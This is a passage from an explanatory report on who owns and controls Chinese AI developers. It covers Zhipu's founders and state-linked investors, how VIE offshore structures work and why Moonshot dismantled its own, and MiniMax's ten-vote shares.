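Hong Kong's listing rules generally treat a group with at least 30% of the votes as controlling shareholders. The prospectus projected that Tang and Liu's group would hold 30.22% after the offering. By July the company had 5.6 million more shares, which matches the extra 15% that the underwriters had an option to take, and this would have reduced the group's stake to 29.8%. A group below 30% still counts as controlling if it can decide who makes up most of the board. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI*, from June 2026, still names Tang and Liu as the key controlling shareholders.

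The group's 27% makes up a larger share of the votes cast when other shareholders don't vote. The group can block any major resolution unless holders of three quarters of the other shares vote for the resolution. It can pass an ordinary resolution alone whenever holders of less than about 37% of the other shares vote.

Tang's own stake in Zhipu is much smaller than the 54.80% that etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial data service, lists for him as of 8 January. That figure is a percentage of Zhipu's unlisted shares only, and it includes the unlisted shares of the whole group, which each member of such a group has to disclose.

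Tang had no seat on the board when the company listed. Three of the nine directors, Liu, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi, belonged to the group, and a fourth was an employee director. The venture firm Legend Capital had nominated a fifth, Li Jiaqing. Another non-executive director, Wang Meng, joined in August 2024, before the first of the large city and district investments.

### The private investors

The largest outside holders are technology groups and venture funds. None has as much as 5% through a single fund.

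| Investor | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legend Capital's main fund | 4.63% | 3.83% |
| Meituan (delivery group) | 4.27% | 3.53% |
| Xinglian Zhaoji and Tongzhi (venture funds under one manager) | 4.12% | 3.40% |
| Ant Group (payments) | 3.99% | 3.30% |
| Capital Today (venture firm) | 2.82% | 2.33% |
| Qiming (venture firm) | 2.49% | 2.05% |
| Huakong Capital (venture firm) | 2.06% | 1.70% |
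| Tencent's investment company | 1.73% | 1.43% |
| Duoxiang Network (held by four senior Alibaba figures) | 1.68% | 1.39% |
| CAS Star | 1.47% | 1.21% |
| Shunwei (venture firm of Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder) | 1.29% | 1.07% |
| Prosperity7 (fund of Saudi Aramco) | 1.23% | 1.02% |

Prosperity7 belongs to a state-owned oil company, so a foreign state also has an interest in Zhipu. Prosperity7 holds almost exactly as much of Zhipu as a fund of Beijing's Daxing District does.

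### How much belongs to the Chinese state?

Whether the state owns Zhipu depends on which investors count as state-linked. At several of them, state bodies supplied most of the money but a private general partner casts the votes. In the largest of these funds, companies under Tianjin's Wuqing District supplied two thirds of the money, but a private firm with a 0.2% stake manages the fund.

The amounts below are what each fund paid Zhipu for new shares. They leave out purchases from other shareholders.

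| State backer (fund) | State share of the fund | Manager | Million yuan | Date | Stake, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuqing District, Tianjin (Haihe Fuxin Youda) | 66% | Private | 950 | Dec 2024 | 3.90% |
| Haidian District, Beijing (Zhongguancun Science City) | 100% | State | 500 | Dec 2024 | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai (Zhuhai Huafa) | About 100% | State | 500 | May 2025 | 2.05% |
| Pudong New District, Shanghai (Zhihui Linghang) | 99.8% | Private | 500 | May 2025 | 2.05% |
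| Hunan Province (Dachen Chuanghong) | At least 4% | State | 106 | 2021–2024 | 2.04% |
| City of Beijing (AI Fund) | 99.5% | State and private | 400 | Nov 2024, May 2025 | 1.98% |
| National pension reserve (Social Security Zhongguancun) | 98% | Private | 229 | Aug 2024–May 2025 | 1.66% |
| Hangzhou (Chengtou Industrial Fund) | 100% | State | 350 | May 2025 | 1.44% |
| Daxing District, Beijing (Daxing Industrial Fund) | 100% | State | 300 | Dec 2024 | 1.23% |
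| Chengdu High-tech Zone (High-tech Orinno) | 100% | State | 300 | May 2025 | 1.23% |
| Kunshan (Qiming Rongkai) | 30% | Private | 63 | 2023–2024 | 1.02% |
| Xiamen (Junlian Jinfan) | 70% | Private | 50 | Nov 2024 | 0.44% |
| Shangcheng District, Hangzhou (Shangcheng Linghang) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 100 | May 2025 | 0.41% |

The Kunshan fund is one of Qiming's, so Qiming's total above includes the fund's stake. Shangcheng Linghang's link to its district is inferred from the fund's name and from Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*, which lists the district's state capital company among the March 2025 investors.

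These holdings give five totals:

| What counts as the state's share | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds whose manager a state body controls or jointly controls | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Only the state's own portion of each fund | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| The whole of any fund that got most of its money from the state | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| The whole of any fund with mostly state money or a state-controlled manager | 20.1% | 16.6% |
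| Every fund in the list | 21.5% | 17.8% |

The first total is the best guide to votes and the second to economic interest. Both are minimums, because the prospectus generally describes an investor's backers only if the investor holds 1% or more of Zhipu, and it names a fund's limited partners only if they hold 30% or more of the fund. Smaller amounts of state money could be in almost any of the venture funds.

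State-owned companies may also have bought shares in the offering. Linklaters counted 11 cornerstone investors, which commit to buy before an offering opens, and put their combined purchases at more than HK$2.98 billion. They bought about 25.7 million shares, or 5.8% of Zhipu at the listing and 5.3% now. Even if every cornerstone investor were state-owned, the highest total for November 2026 would rise to about 23%, below the founders' 27%.

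Zhipu depended more on state money in its last year as an unlisted company than its overall fundraising total shows. The ten funds with mostly state money invested about 4.1 billion yuan, nearly half of everything Zhipu raised before the listing, but they supplied 83% of the final private round, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They got less than a fifth of the company because they invested late and paid 60.5 yuan a share, compared with 3.9 yuan in the first round (both adjusted for a later share split).

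Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reported that Shanghai investors put in 1 billion yuan, but the Pudong fund's shares account for only 500 million. Zhipu issued no more shares between that purchase and its listing, so the other 500 million, if it was invested, did not become equity in that period.

### What the local governments got in return

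Some of the local governments that invested in Zhipu may have required it to put their money into a local subsidiary. In October 2024 Zhipu formed a company in Tianjin with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, and two months later the Wuqing fund invested exactly that amount in Zhipu. Beijing Knowledge Xingyao, a subsidiary formed in September 2024, has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, the same amount that the Daxing fund invested in December. A local government that wants jobs and tax revenue has good reason to set such a condition, but the investment contracts are not public, and the matching amounts do not prove that one existed.

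Zhipu also has wholly owned subsidiaries named after Hangzhou, Shanghai, Chengdu and Zhuhai, whose funds all invested in 2025. But it has others named after Nanjing and Shenzhen, which are not among the state backers above, so a local subsidiary alone is not evidence of a bargain with that city. It also does not show whether Zhipu promised the city an office of a certain size or a computing centre.

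Zhuhai's fund first provided money as a loan that it could convert into shares. It agreed to lend 100 million yuan in January 2025 and 400 million in March, and it converted the debt in May. Global Neighbours reports that the money was meant to support development of the GLM models.

Before the listing, Zhipu's outside investors, both private and state, had special rights. They could nominate directors, get information about the company and buy into new share issues, and they were protected if Zhipu later sold shares at a lower price. If Zhipu were wound up or sold, they would be paid before ordinary shareholders. They could also make Zhipu buy back their shares in certain circumstances.

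The buy-back right was the most powerful of these. At the end of October 2025, Zhipu's accounts listed the investors' redeemable shares as a debt of 9.9 billion yuan, and it had 2.6 billion yuan in the bank. It could not have bought back the shares if many investors had asked at once.

An agreement of 27 June 2025 suspended the investors' buy-back right just before Zhipu applied to list. The right would have returned if Zhipu had withdrawn its application, if the exchange or a regulator had rejected it, or if the listing had not happened within 12 months. The investors, including eight city and district governments with 3.8 billion yuan at stake, would have had strong leverage over Zhipu if it had missed that deadline. Zhipu listed almost six months early. The other special rights ended automatically just before trading began, so the state funds lost the contractual power they had as early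 investors. The state investors still have their votes and whatever influence they have as governments.

### The US Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a US licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. The department said Zhipu's AI research advances China's military modernisation. Because that reason is about Zhipu's research, the listing is weak evidence about who owns the company.

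State investors kept investing after the entry. The eight largest city and district funds put in 3.8 billion yuan, about half before the entry and half afterward.

Zhipu said in its prospectus that it had lawfully bought hardware with American AI chips in the past, but nothing covered by the US rules since August 2023. It now rents computing power from Chinese cloud companies, and said it had bought no AI chips since the US put it on the list. Its directors saw no material harm to the business, provided that the US did not widen the restrictions, and the company said no major investor, customer or supplier had left because of them. Zhipu had set up an export-control programme and wanted to come off the list, but had not yet applied.

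This reply covers the effects of the entry and compliance, but not the military allegation. A company also has a strong incentive to play down a threat to its supplies in a prospectus. The claim about chips may be incomplete, because a developer that rents computing power can still depend on American chips in someone else's data centre.

### State-backed or founder-run?

The main evidence that Zhipu is state-backed is that state-linked funds carried its last private round when it was losing more than 2 billion yuan every six months. Its customers also include public bodies, and it built a model that helps cities monitor bus traffic. Its five largest customers supplied 40% of revenue in the first half of 2025, though that figure does not separate state customers from private ones. Officials have also embraced the company. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing*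 (2026) presents the listing as proof of the city's lead in AI. In Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), a press release from a government-owned technology park in Hong Kong, Liu thanks the Hong Kong government for its support.

The distribution of voting rights supports the other description, because the state's holdings are split among more than ten governments and public bodies, several of which compete for the same companies. Before the listing, the three Beijing funds together had 5.3%, and every other local government had less than 4%. The prospectus treats the outside investors as independent of one another and reports no voting agreement among them.

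If every fund in the list nevertheless voted together against the founders, they would have 17.8% against the founders' 27.3%, so they would need many private shareholders on their side to win an ordinary vote. They could block a major resolution by themselves only if the holders of less than about 15% of the remaining shares voted. An official in Beijing could try to coordinate the funds, but would be relying on state authority rather than the shares.

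The founders, Liu and Tang, nonetheless have much weaker control over Zhipu than Liang has over DeepSeek, because they need other shareholders to agree with them or abstain. "State-backed" fairly describes how Zhipu funded its growth up to 2025, but calling the company "state-owned" is wrong on any of the five totals.

Zhipu's need for state money has also fallen since the listing. In July 2026 it sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each and raised HK$31.4 billion, according to Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). The shares made up 4.25% of the enlarged company, and their sale raised more than three times as much as all the private rounds combined. Public Technologies (2026), summarising Zhipu's filing, reported that the company planned to place the shares with at least six investors and expected none to become a substantial shareholder. Zhipu issued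 about 22 million more shares by the end of November.

The next change could come on 8 January 2027, when the ban on sales ends. The July price was almost 24 times what the state funds had paid in the final private round, so they have good reason to take some profit. About 44% of the shares held by the ten funds with mostly state money are Hong Kong shares that they could sell on the exchange. The rest are unlisted, and the funds would have to convert them first. If the funds sold all their Hong Kong shares, their combined stake would fall from 14.9% to 8.4%.

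## How do offshore structures give control, and why did Moonshot leave its own?

In an offshore structure like Moonshot's, investors own shares in a Cayman Islands company, which controls a mainland business through a chain of companies and a set of contracts, without owning the business's shares. Moonshot had raised about $2.2 billion this way by April 2026, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). A month later, it told shareholders it would dismantle the structure, because China's securities regulator was otherwise unlikely to approve a Hong Kong listing.

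### The four companies

The Cayman company is at the top. Founders, staff and investors hold its shares, and it would normally be the company that lists. It owns all of a Hong Kong company, which is used mainly to lower the Chinese tax on dividends. The Hong Kong company owns all of a mainland company, called a wholly foreign-owned enterprise (WFOE).

The chain of ownership stops before the fourth company, the operating company, which holds the licences and runs the app or website. Its registered shareholders are Chinese citizens, usually the founders, who act as nominees for the companies above it.

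The term "variable interest entity" comes from American accounting rules written after the Enron scandal. They required companies to include in their accounts any business whose profits and losses they effectively took on, even if they owned none of its shares. A Cayman company can therefore report the operating company's revenue as its own.

Some red-chip structures do not use the contracts, because the WFOE can run a business directly if the law lets foreigners own it outright. Many groups split the work, so that the WFOE employs the engineers and owns the code while the operating company holds the licences. The Hong Kong exchange expects this kind of split, because it accepts control by contract only where a limit on foreign ownership makes the contracts necessary.

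### What each contract does

The WFOE normally signs four contracts with the operating company and its nominees, and the nominees' spouses sign a fifth document.

| Contract | What the WFOE gets | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive services agreement | The operating company's profit, as a fee for technical services | Tax officials can challenge the price |
| Voting proxy | The nominees' votes | Chinese law generally lets people withdraw such an authority, though they may owe damages |
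| Purchase option | The right to buy the nominees' shares at the lowest lawful price | Where the law bars foreign owners, the WFOE has to name a Chinese buyer |
| Share pledge | A claim on the nominees' shares if they break the other contracts | It takes effect only on registration, and enforcing it usually means a sale, not a transfer to the WFOE |
| Spousal consent | A promise not to claim the shares after a divorce or death | It binds only a spouse who has signed it |

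Suppose, leaving value-added tax aside, that the operating company earns 1 yuan and pays all of it to the WFOE as a service fee. The WFOE pays 25 fen (hundredths of a yuan) in income tax at the standard rate. It must also put a tenth of what remains into a reserve, until that reserve reaches half of its registered capital. It can then pay the other 67.5 fen to the Hong Kong company as a dividend. China withholds 10% of this, or 5% if the Hong Kong company qualifies for the lower rate, so about 61 to 64 fen reach Hong Kong. The money can pass to the Cayman company without further tax, but investors receive it only if the Cayman board declares a dividend.

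When a developer makes losses, money flows the other way. Investors' dollars go from the Cayman company through Hong Kong into the WFOE, which spends them on staff and computing or lends them to the operating company.

Control also passes down the chain of companies. A founder who owns 20% of the Cayman company's shares, each carrying ten votes while all other shares carry one, casts 71% of the votes and so chooses its board. That board chooses the Hong Kong company's directors, who choose the WFOE's. The WFOE then uses its proxy to cast every vote in the operating company. As with DeepSeek's partnerships, an investor who owns 10% of the Cayman company has no votes in the operating company.

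The chain is weakest at the last link, because the registry still lists the nominees as the owners even if they ignore the proxy and vote the shares themselves. They often also hold the company's seal, which banks and officials expect to see on its documents. The Taiwanese games group GigaMedia faced this problem in 2010, when the former head of its Shanghai operator, T2CN, kept the operator's seals and licences.

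The founder who runs the Cayman company is usually also the main nominee. Investors who vote the founder off the company's board may then have to sue the founder to get the business back.

### Why founders used it

The internet portal Sina used the structure to list on Nasdaq in 2000, and most of China's large internet companies followed. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* notes that the parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are registered in the Cayman Islands.

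Founders had a legal and a financial reason to use offshore structures. China publishes a "negative list" of industries in which it restricts foreign investment. The 2024 edition caps foreign ownership of most value-added telecom services, which include many commercial websites, at 50%. It bars foreigners from investing in online news, online publishing and online video. The list has no entry for AI models, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public normally needs a telecom licence. Caixin calls the position of language model developers a grey area, because rules on data security, privacy and algorithms also apply to them.

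The financial reason for using an offshore company was to raise dollar venture capital. Funds that raise dollars from American pension funds and universities want familiar law, preferred shares, and a way to sell their stake that doesn't depend on China's currency controls. A Cayman company offers all of this, and its shares can trade in New York or Hong Kong.

### Alipay, 2011

Alibaba's loss of its payment business is the best-known failure of VIE contracts. Yahoo owned about 43% of Alibaba at the time and Japan's SoftBank about 30%, so Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, was foreign-owned. In 2009 and 2010, Alibaba sold Alipay for a total of about 330 million yuan to a mainland company controlled by Alibaba's chairman, Jack Ma. VIE contracts kept Alipay within the group after the sale.

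China's central bank was then introducing licences for payment companies, but had yet to set the terms for those with foreign investors. Early in 2011 it asked applicants to declare any foreign control, including control by contract. Ma ended the contracts, Alibaba stopped counting Alipay in its accounts, and Alipay received its licence in May.

Yahoo said it learned of the sale and the end of the contracts only on 31 March 2011, and that neither Alibaba's board nor its shareholders had approved them. Ma argued that Alipay could not have got a licence otherwise. People still dispute whether the central bank required the contracts to end.

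The investors got something back in a settlement in July 2011. Alibaba would receive 37.5% of Alipay's value if Alipay listed or changed owners, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. Until then, Alipay would pay Alibaba just under half of its pre-tax profit. The investors could negotiate these terms because the founder still needed them. No court enforced the contracts, which had offered no protection because the founder both ran the foreign-owned side and owned the mainland side, so he could end them.

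### What courts and regulators have said

Chinese courts have neither endorsed nor struck down the VIE structure in general. In 2012 the Supreme People's Court voided an arrangement under which a mainland company held shares in Minsheng Bank for Chinachem, a Hong Kong group. It found that the parties had used a lawful form to hide an unlawful purpose, evading limits on foreign investors. The case concerned a nominee shareholding, not a full VIE, but critics can make the same argument against VIEs.

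Four years later, the same court heard a challenge to the sale of a school to the mainland VIE of Ambow, a US-listed education company. The seller argued that the deal put foreign money into a type of schooling closed to foreign investors. The court upheld the purchase agreement, but it did not have to decide whether the VIE contracts were valid because the agreement was not one of them.

Lawmakers have also avoided the question. Under a 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law, whether a company counted as foreign would have depended on who controlled it, including through contracts. The final law, in force since 2020, does not mention these contracts, but it covers foreign investment "by other means", which officials could interpret to include a VIE.

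Individual regulators have been more direct. In 2011 the Commerce Ministry told foreign buyers not to use contractual control to avoid a security review. In July 2021 the central government barred foreign capital from school-subject tutoring, explicitly including capital invested through VIEs. Foreign shareholders in the listed tutoring companies lost most of their money, even though the contracts had not failed.

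The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued trial measures on overseas listings in 2023. They cover mainland companies that list abroad directly and offshore companies whose business is mainly on the mainland. A company must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying to an exchange outside the mainland, including Hong Kong's. The CSRC said at the time that it would consult other ministries and accept filings from VIE companies that met the requirements, but it did not promise to accept them quickly.

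### The regulator's stance in 2026

By 17 April 2026 the CSRC had received 470 filings under these rules, and Caixin counted 28, or 6%, from companies with VIEs. That share is weak evidence of hostility to VIEs, since many applicants don't need one. The CSRC cleared one VIE company, the software developer Manycore Tech, on 12 February. Caixin found no other VIE approvals or new applications in the following two months, which is stronger evidence.

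There was still no formal ban on VIEs. According to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*, applicants had to justify keeping a VIE, and the regulator preferred companies based on the mainland. A direct listing makes the owners easier to trace and suits state investors, who need approval to invest in an offshore company. StepFun, a Shanghai developer with several state-linked backers, converted its mainland company into a joint stock company on 3 April, probably for this reason.

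In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent maker started by Chinese founders. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding structure there and in the Cayman Islands. In late April 2026, the Chinese government nevertheless ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal.

Existing law already allowed this. China's measures on the security review of foreign investment, in force since January 2021, cover direct and indirect purchases of control over important information technology and internet services. If reviewers prohibit a completed deal, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position. The Foreign Investment Law makes the reviewers' decision final. The order extended these powers to a company that no longer had a Chinese entity.

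Morgan Lewis concludes that this kind of restructuring moves regulatory risk between countries without removing it. Beijing may still consider a company Chinese after it cuts its Chinese ties to satisfy Washington, and each government can cite the other's claim to support its own.

The Information linked the Manus order to the new signals from the securities regulator, the CSRC, which prompted Moonshot and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai to consider moving onshore. The order cannot be the whole explanation, because approvals for VIE companies had stopped before it was issued. But it probably removed any hope that the CSRC would soon relax its position.

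US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 also prohibit American investors from financing Chinese developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the rules exempt publicly traded shares. A listing could therefore allow Americans to invest who could not join a private round.

### How Moonshot moved

Moonshot first asked for an exemption so that it could keep its structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The article adds that Moonshot's decision to unwind the structure indicated it was unlikely to get an exemption. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) confirms that the email to shareholders went out in the week of 19 May.

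When a company unwinds a VIE, each offshore investor either sells its stake or exchanges its Cayman shares for shares in the mainland operating company. The operating company then usually buys the WFOE, the parties cancel the contracts, and the empty offshore companies close. Caixin estimated that this takes six to twelve months, plus time for regulatory reviews. It expected the process to be harder for Moonshot than for StepFun, because Moonshot's offshore investors had rights to options, exits and buy-backs that Moonshot would have to renegotiate.

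Moonshot planned to let dollar funds stay by turning the mainland company into a joint venture with foreign shareholders. Its registry entries show how quickly the company changed after that:

| Reported in 2026 | Registered capital, million yuan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | 1.00 | Yang Zhilin holds 78.97% |
| 9 July | 1.52 | A social security fund vehicle and a Hexie fund join |
| 30 July | 1.52 | Conversion to a joint stock company |
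| 14 August | 2.24 | Capital up 47% |
| 24 September | 11.58 | Capital up 417% |
| 10 October | 14.37 | Capital up 24% |

Moonshot's new shareholders in July included a fund that invests money from China's national pension reserve in the Yangtze delta, according to Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Moonshot was bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of getting its listing approved.

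The conversion to a joint stock company took effect on 29 July, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记* (2026). In the same filing, Moonshot added its president, Zhang Yutong, as a director and Song Sijia as head of finance. By then, Moonshot had sent investors a resolution on a Hong Kong listing, as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September, aiming to raise $3 billion. China Money Network names Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank as its banks. On 10 September DoNews, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Moonshot was still dismantling its VIE and might add a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes the possible second listing to Moonshot's need for cash and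 the queue of applicants in Hong Kong.

According to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was completing its exit from its offshore structure by deactivating the Cayman company and transferring investors' stakes to the main Chinese company. *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (Seyfferth, 2026) covered the same step a day later. Once the exit is complete, MiniMax will be the only one of the four developers with a Cayman parent.

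### Who owns Moonshot now?

Yang held his 78.97% in the spring as a nominee, as registered shareholders in a VIE do, so it did not make him the owner of four fifths of Moonshot. Most of the company's value belonged to investors in the Cayman company, who did not appear in the mainland registry.

A legal dispute is a better clue to the founders' true stake. Yang and Moonshot's chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, had earlier co-founded Recurrent.ai, an AI software company, which received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares. Recurrent and some of its investors now want compensation equal to another 10.5% of those original shares. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person who said the compensation could be worth more than $700 million at a $30 billion valuation.

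That sum is about 2.3% of $30 billion. If 10.5% of the original shares equals 2.3% of Moonshot, all the original shares equal about 22%. Recurrent's holding would be about 2% of the company, leaving roughly 20% for Yang and the other original holders. This estimate is rough because it depends on one unnamed person's figure, and Yang may have received more shares since. Later funding rounds will have lowered the percentage. Still, the estimate makes an interest near 79% very unlikely.

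The registry is little help with the current figure. 财经网's *月之暗面增资至约1437万* (2026) names Yang, the Hexie fund and Zhou Xinyu, a co-founder, among the shareholders in October. But a joint stock company has to list only its promoters, so the registry may omit investors who joined after 29 July.

The capital increases are also ambiguous, because 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026) and 证券时报's *月之暗面注册资本增至1157.53万元 增幅达417.09%* give the amounts in August and September but not the subscribers. If Yang kept his original 789,680 yuan of capital and bought none of the new shares, he would have 5.5% of the October total. If the September increase was instead a free issue to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which companies often make before a listing, he would have about 28%. He may also have transferred some of his nominee shares to their real owners.

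What is known about the main holders is this:

| Holder | What is known of the stake |
|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Largest registered holder before July; current percentage not public |
| Zhou Xinyu | Registered shareholder; percentage not public |
| Recurrent.ai | 9.5% of the original shares, or about 2% of Moonshot in June if it kept them |
| Alibaba | Led a $1 billion round in February 2024 |
| Tencent | Joined a $500 million round in December 2025 |
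| IDG Capital | Led the December 2025 round; the Hexie fund belongs to its family of yuan funds |
| HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China), 5Y Capital, Capital Today, ZhenFund | Venture funds that invested offshore |
| Meituan, China Mobile, CPE | Joined the $2 billion round in May 2026 |
| Xiaohongshu | Invested offshore before April 2026 |
| Social security fund vehicle | Registered shareholder since July 2026 |

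Recurrent's lawyers allege in a letter that Zhang Yutong received a significant holding in Moonshot and that this was hidden from Recurrent's shareholders, but Reuters could not confirm this. Yang has said that Zhang's pay reflected her professional abilities.

### Which courts hear disputes

Shareholders in a Cayman company can sue in the Cayman courts, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London, and their investment contracts often send disputes to arbitration in Hong Kong. Recurrent's claims against Yang and Zhang Yutao, for example, have been in arbitration in Hong Kong since 2024, and Recurrent is considering a separate action against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

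Recurrent accuses the two founders of setting up Moonshot without its board's permission and of enriching themselves at its expense. Yang denies this and says he had an agreement with the board members. The parties were in settlement talks in October. Moving the company does not end an existing arbitration, and mainland courts can enforce Hong Kong awards under a long-standing arrangement.

New disputes over the company itself will go to mainland courts, which have exclusive jurisdiction under Chinese law over the validity of a mainland company's resolutions and over its dissolution. Shareholders can still agree to arbitrate a breach of contract in Hong Kong, but an investor who says Yang pushed an improper resolution through a shareholders' meeting would have to challenge it on the mainland.

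The dispute could also affect the listing, because the CSRC's 2023 measures bar an overseas listing if there is a major dispute over who owns the controlling shareholder's shares. Recurrent is asking for compensation, which would not change who owns Yang's shares if Moonshot's executives could pay it in cash. A person with knowledge of the case told Reuters that the dispute could complicate the listing but was not expected to put it at risk.

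### How foreign investors sell

Foreign holders will have to wait longer to sell their shares. The law that bars Zhipu's early investors from selling for a year after listing will now apply to Moonshot's too. No such law applies to investors in a Cayman company, though underwriters usually make them agree to hold their shares for about six months. If Moonshot lists in March 2027, its early investors could not sell before March 2028.

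Some investors will also need to convert their shares. As at Zhipu, shares that investors bought before the listing can trade in Hong Kong only after the company files with the CSRC to convert them into H shares. Investors can then sell them like any other Hong Kong shares and receive Hong Kong dollars outside the mainland.

Leaving its offshore structure made it harder for Moonshot's investors to use a contractual right to be bought out, which would return their money without a listing. A Cayman company can usually buy back preferred shares as long as it can still pay its debts. A mainland company generally has to reduce its registered capital first, which requires a two-thirds vote and notice to its creditors.

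### Does Yang keep extra votes?

Cayman companies commonly give founders shares with ten votes each. Whether Moonshot's Cayman company did is not public, because the Cayman Islands do not publish companies' articles of association or shareholder lists. With 20% of the shares, Yang would have needed such shares or a similar arrangement to hold a majority of the votes by himself.

Any extra votes he had offshore do not pass automatically to the mainland company. Moonshot could have recreated them there. Since July 2024 the Company Law has allowed a joint stock company to issue shares with more votes than ordinary ones, provided it does so before offering shares to the public. The extra votes do not count in elections to the audit committee. Both Hong Kong and the STAR Market have rules for listing companies with such shares, but the exchange would have to accept Moonshot's arrangement.

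Yang could also keep control by signing an acting-in-concert agreement with his co-founders, as Zhipu's founders did, or by running the partnerships that hold employees' shares. Without extra votes or one of these arrangements, he would have only the votes of his own shares. His percentage is not public, but each of the estimates above puts it well below half, so the other shareholders could outvote him if they acted together. Investors also had unusual bargaining power in 2026, because Moonshot needed them to exchange their shares. The prospectus will have to disclose what they agreed.

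### What Beijing can block

Beijing could already use the CSRC filing to stop Moonshot from listing, and it could withdraw the company's licences. Leaving the offshore structure mainly changes how Beijing can control a sale. A foreign buyer of the Cayman company could have completed the purchase offshore, leaving Beijing to order its reversal afterwards, as happened to Meta. A buyer of the mainland company has to record the change of ownership with Chinese authorities, who can stop the sale before it goes through.

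Foreign shareholders in the mainland company are also directly subject to the limits that the VIE was built to avoid. The 50% cap on telecom services may be manageable, because a 2024 pilot scheme lifts it for several kinds of service in Beijing and three other places. This could allow Moonshot to keep both its licence and its dollar funds.

The stricter limit applies to businesses closed to foreigners. Under the 2024 negative list, a mainland company with such a business needs government approval to list abroad. Foreign investors may not take part in its management, and their holdings must stay within the caps for mainland-listed shares, which are 10% for one investor and 30% for all foreign investors combined. If officials decided that part of Kimi counted as online publishing or video, Moonshot would have to move that part out or reduce foreign investors' stakes. Shares that Alibaba or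 Tencent hold through offshore companies could count toward the limit, even though both groups run their main businesses in China.

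## Who controls MiniMax?

Yan Junjie controls MiniMax with a minority of its shares. In August 2026 he held an economic interest of about 22% but 69% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. No other shareholder held more than 7% of the votes. Yan's extra votes are disclosed in a prospectus and limited by the Hong Kong exchange, whereas Liang's control of DeepSeek depends on partnership agreements that outsiders can't read.

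The listed company is MiniMax Group Inc., which Yan formed in the Cayman Islands in June 2021. Its shares began trading on 9 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. The cover of MiniMax's prospectus describes the company as "controlled through weighted voting rights" and warns that the interests of those who hold these rights may differ from those of other shareholders.

### One vote or ten

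Class A shares, which trade in Hong Kong, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. The two classes are otherwise alike, so they pay the same dividends per share. Only Yan and his co-founder Yun Yeyi, the company's president, hold Class B shares.

If a fraction *f* of all shares carries ten votes, those shares supply 10*f* votes for every share in the company, and the others supply 1 − *f*. The total is 1 + 9*f*, so the ten-vote shares cast this proportion of the votes:

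10*f* / (1 + 9*f*)

Under the prospectus's assumptions, MiniMax would have 305.4 million shares after the offering, 81.1 million of them Class B. That makes *f* 0.2655, so the formula gives Class B holders 78.3% of the votes. Yan's 74.1 million Class B shares carry 71.6% of the votes, and the 5 million Class A shares he controls add 0.5%. His total matches the 72.05% stated in the prospectus. Yun holds the remaining 7 million Class B shares, which carry 6.8% of the votes.

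Holders of ten-vote shares can control a company's votes while owning a small part of it. They have a majority of the votes if their shares make up more than one eleventh of all shares, and at least two thirds if their shares make up one sixth or more.

MiniMax has issued more shares since the prospectus, all of them Class A. The exchange allowed it to enlarge the offering. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) confirms that the company also sold 35.6 million new shares to investors in July. The latest share count is in a circular to shareholders, MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

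| Date | Shares in issue, million | Yan's economic interest | Yan's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, before the listing | 280.1 | 27.7% | 74.9% |
| Listing, as the prospectus assumed | 305.4 | 25.4% | 72.1% |
| June 2026 | 313.6 | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| August 2026 | 349.2 | 22.2% | 69.1% |

Other published figures differ slightly. The circular puts Yan's stake at 22.65% because it counts all the shares of a company that Yun partly owns. etnet's *Super Quote* gives Yan 71.01% of the votes at the end of June because it counts only his Class B shares.

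### Yan's companies and his trust

Yan holds his shares through four companies in the British Virgin Islands.

| Company | Shares in MiniMax | Who owns the company |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha EXP | 62,593,180 Class B | 99% a trust for Yan's benefit, 1% Yan |
| MiniMax Awakening | 11,509,339 Class B | Yan |
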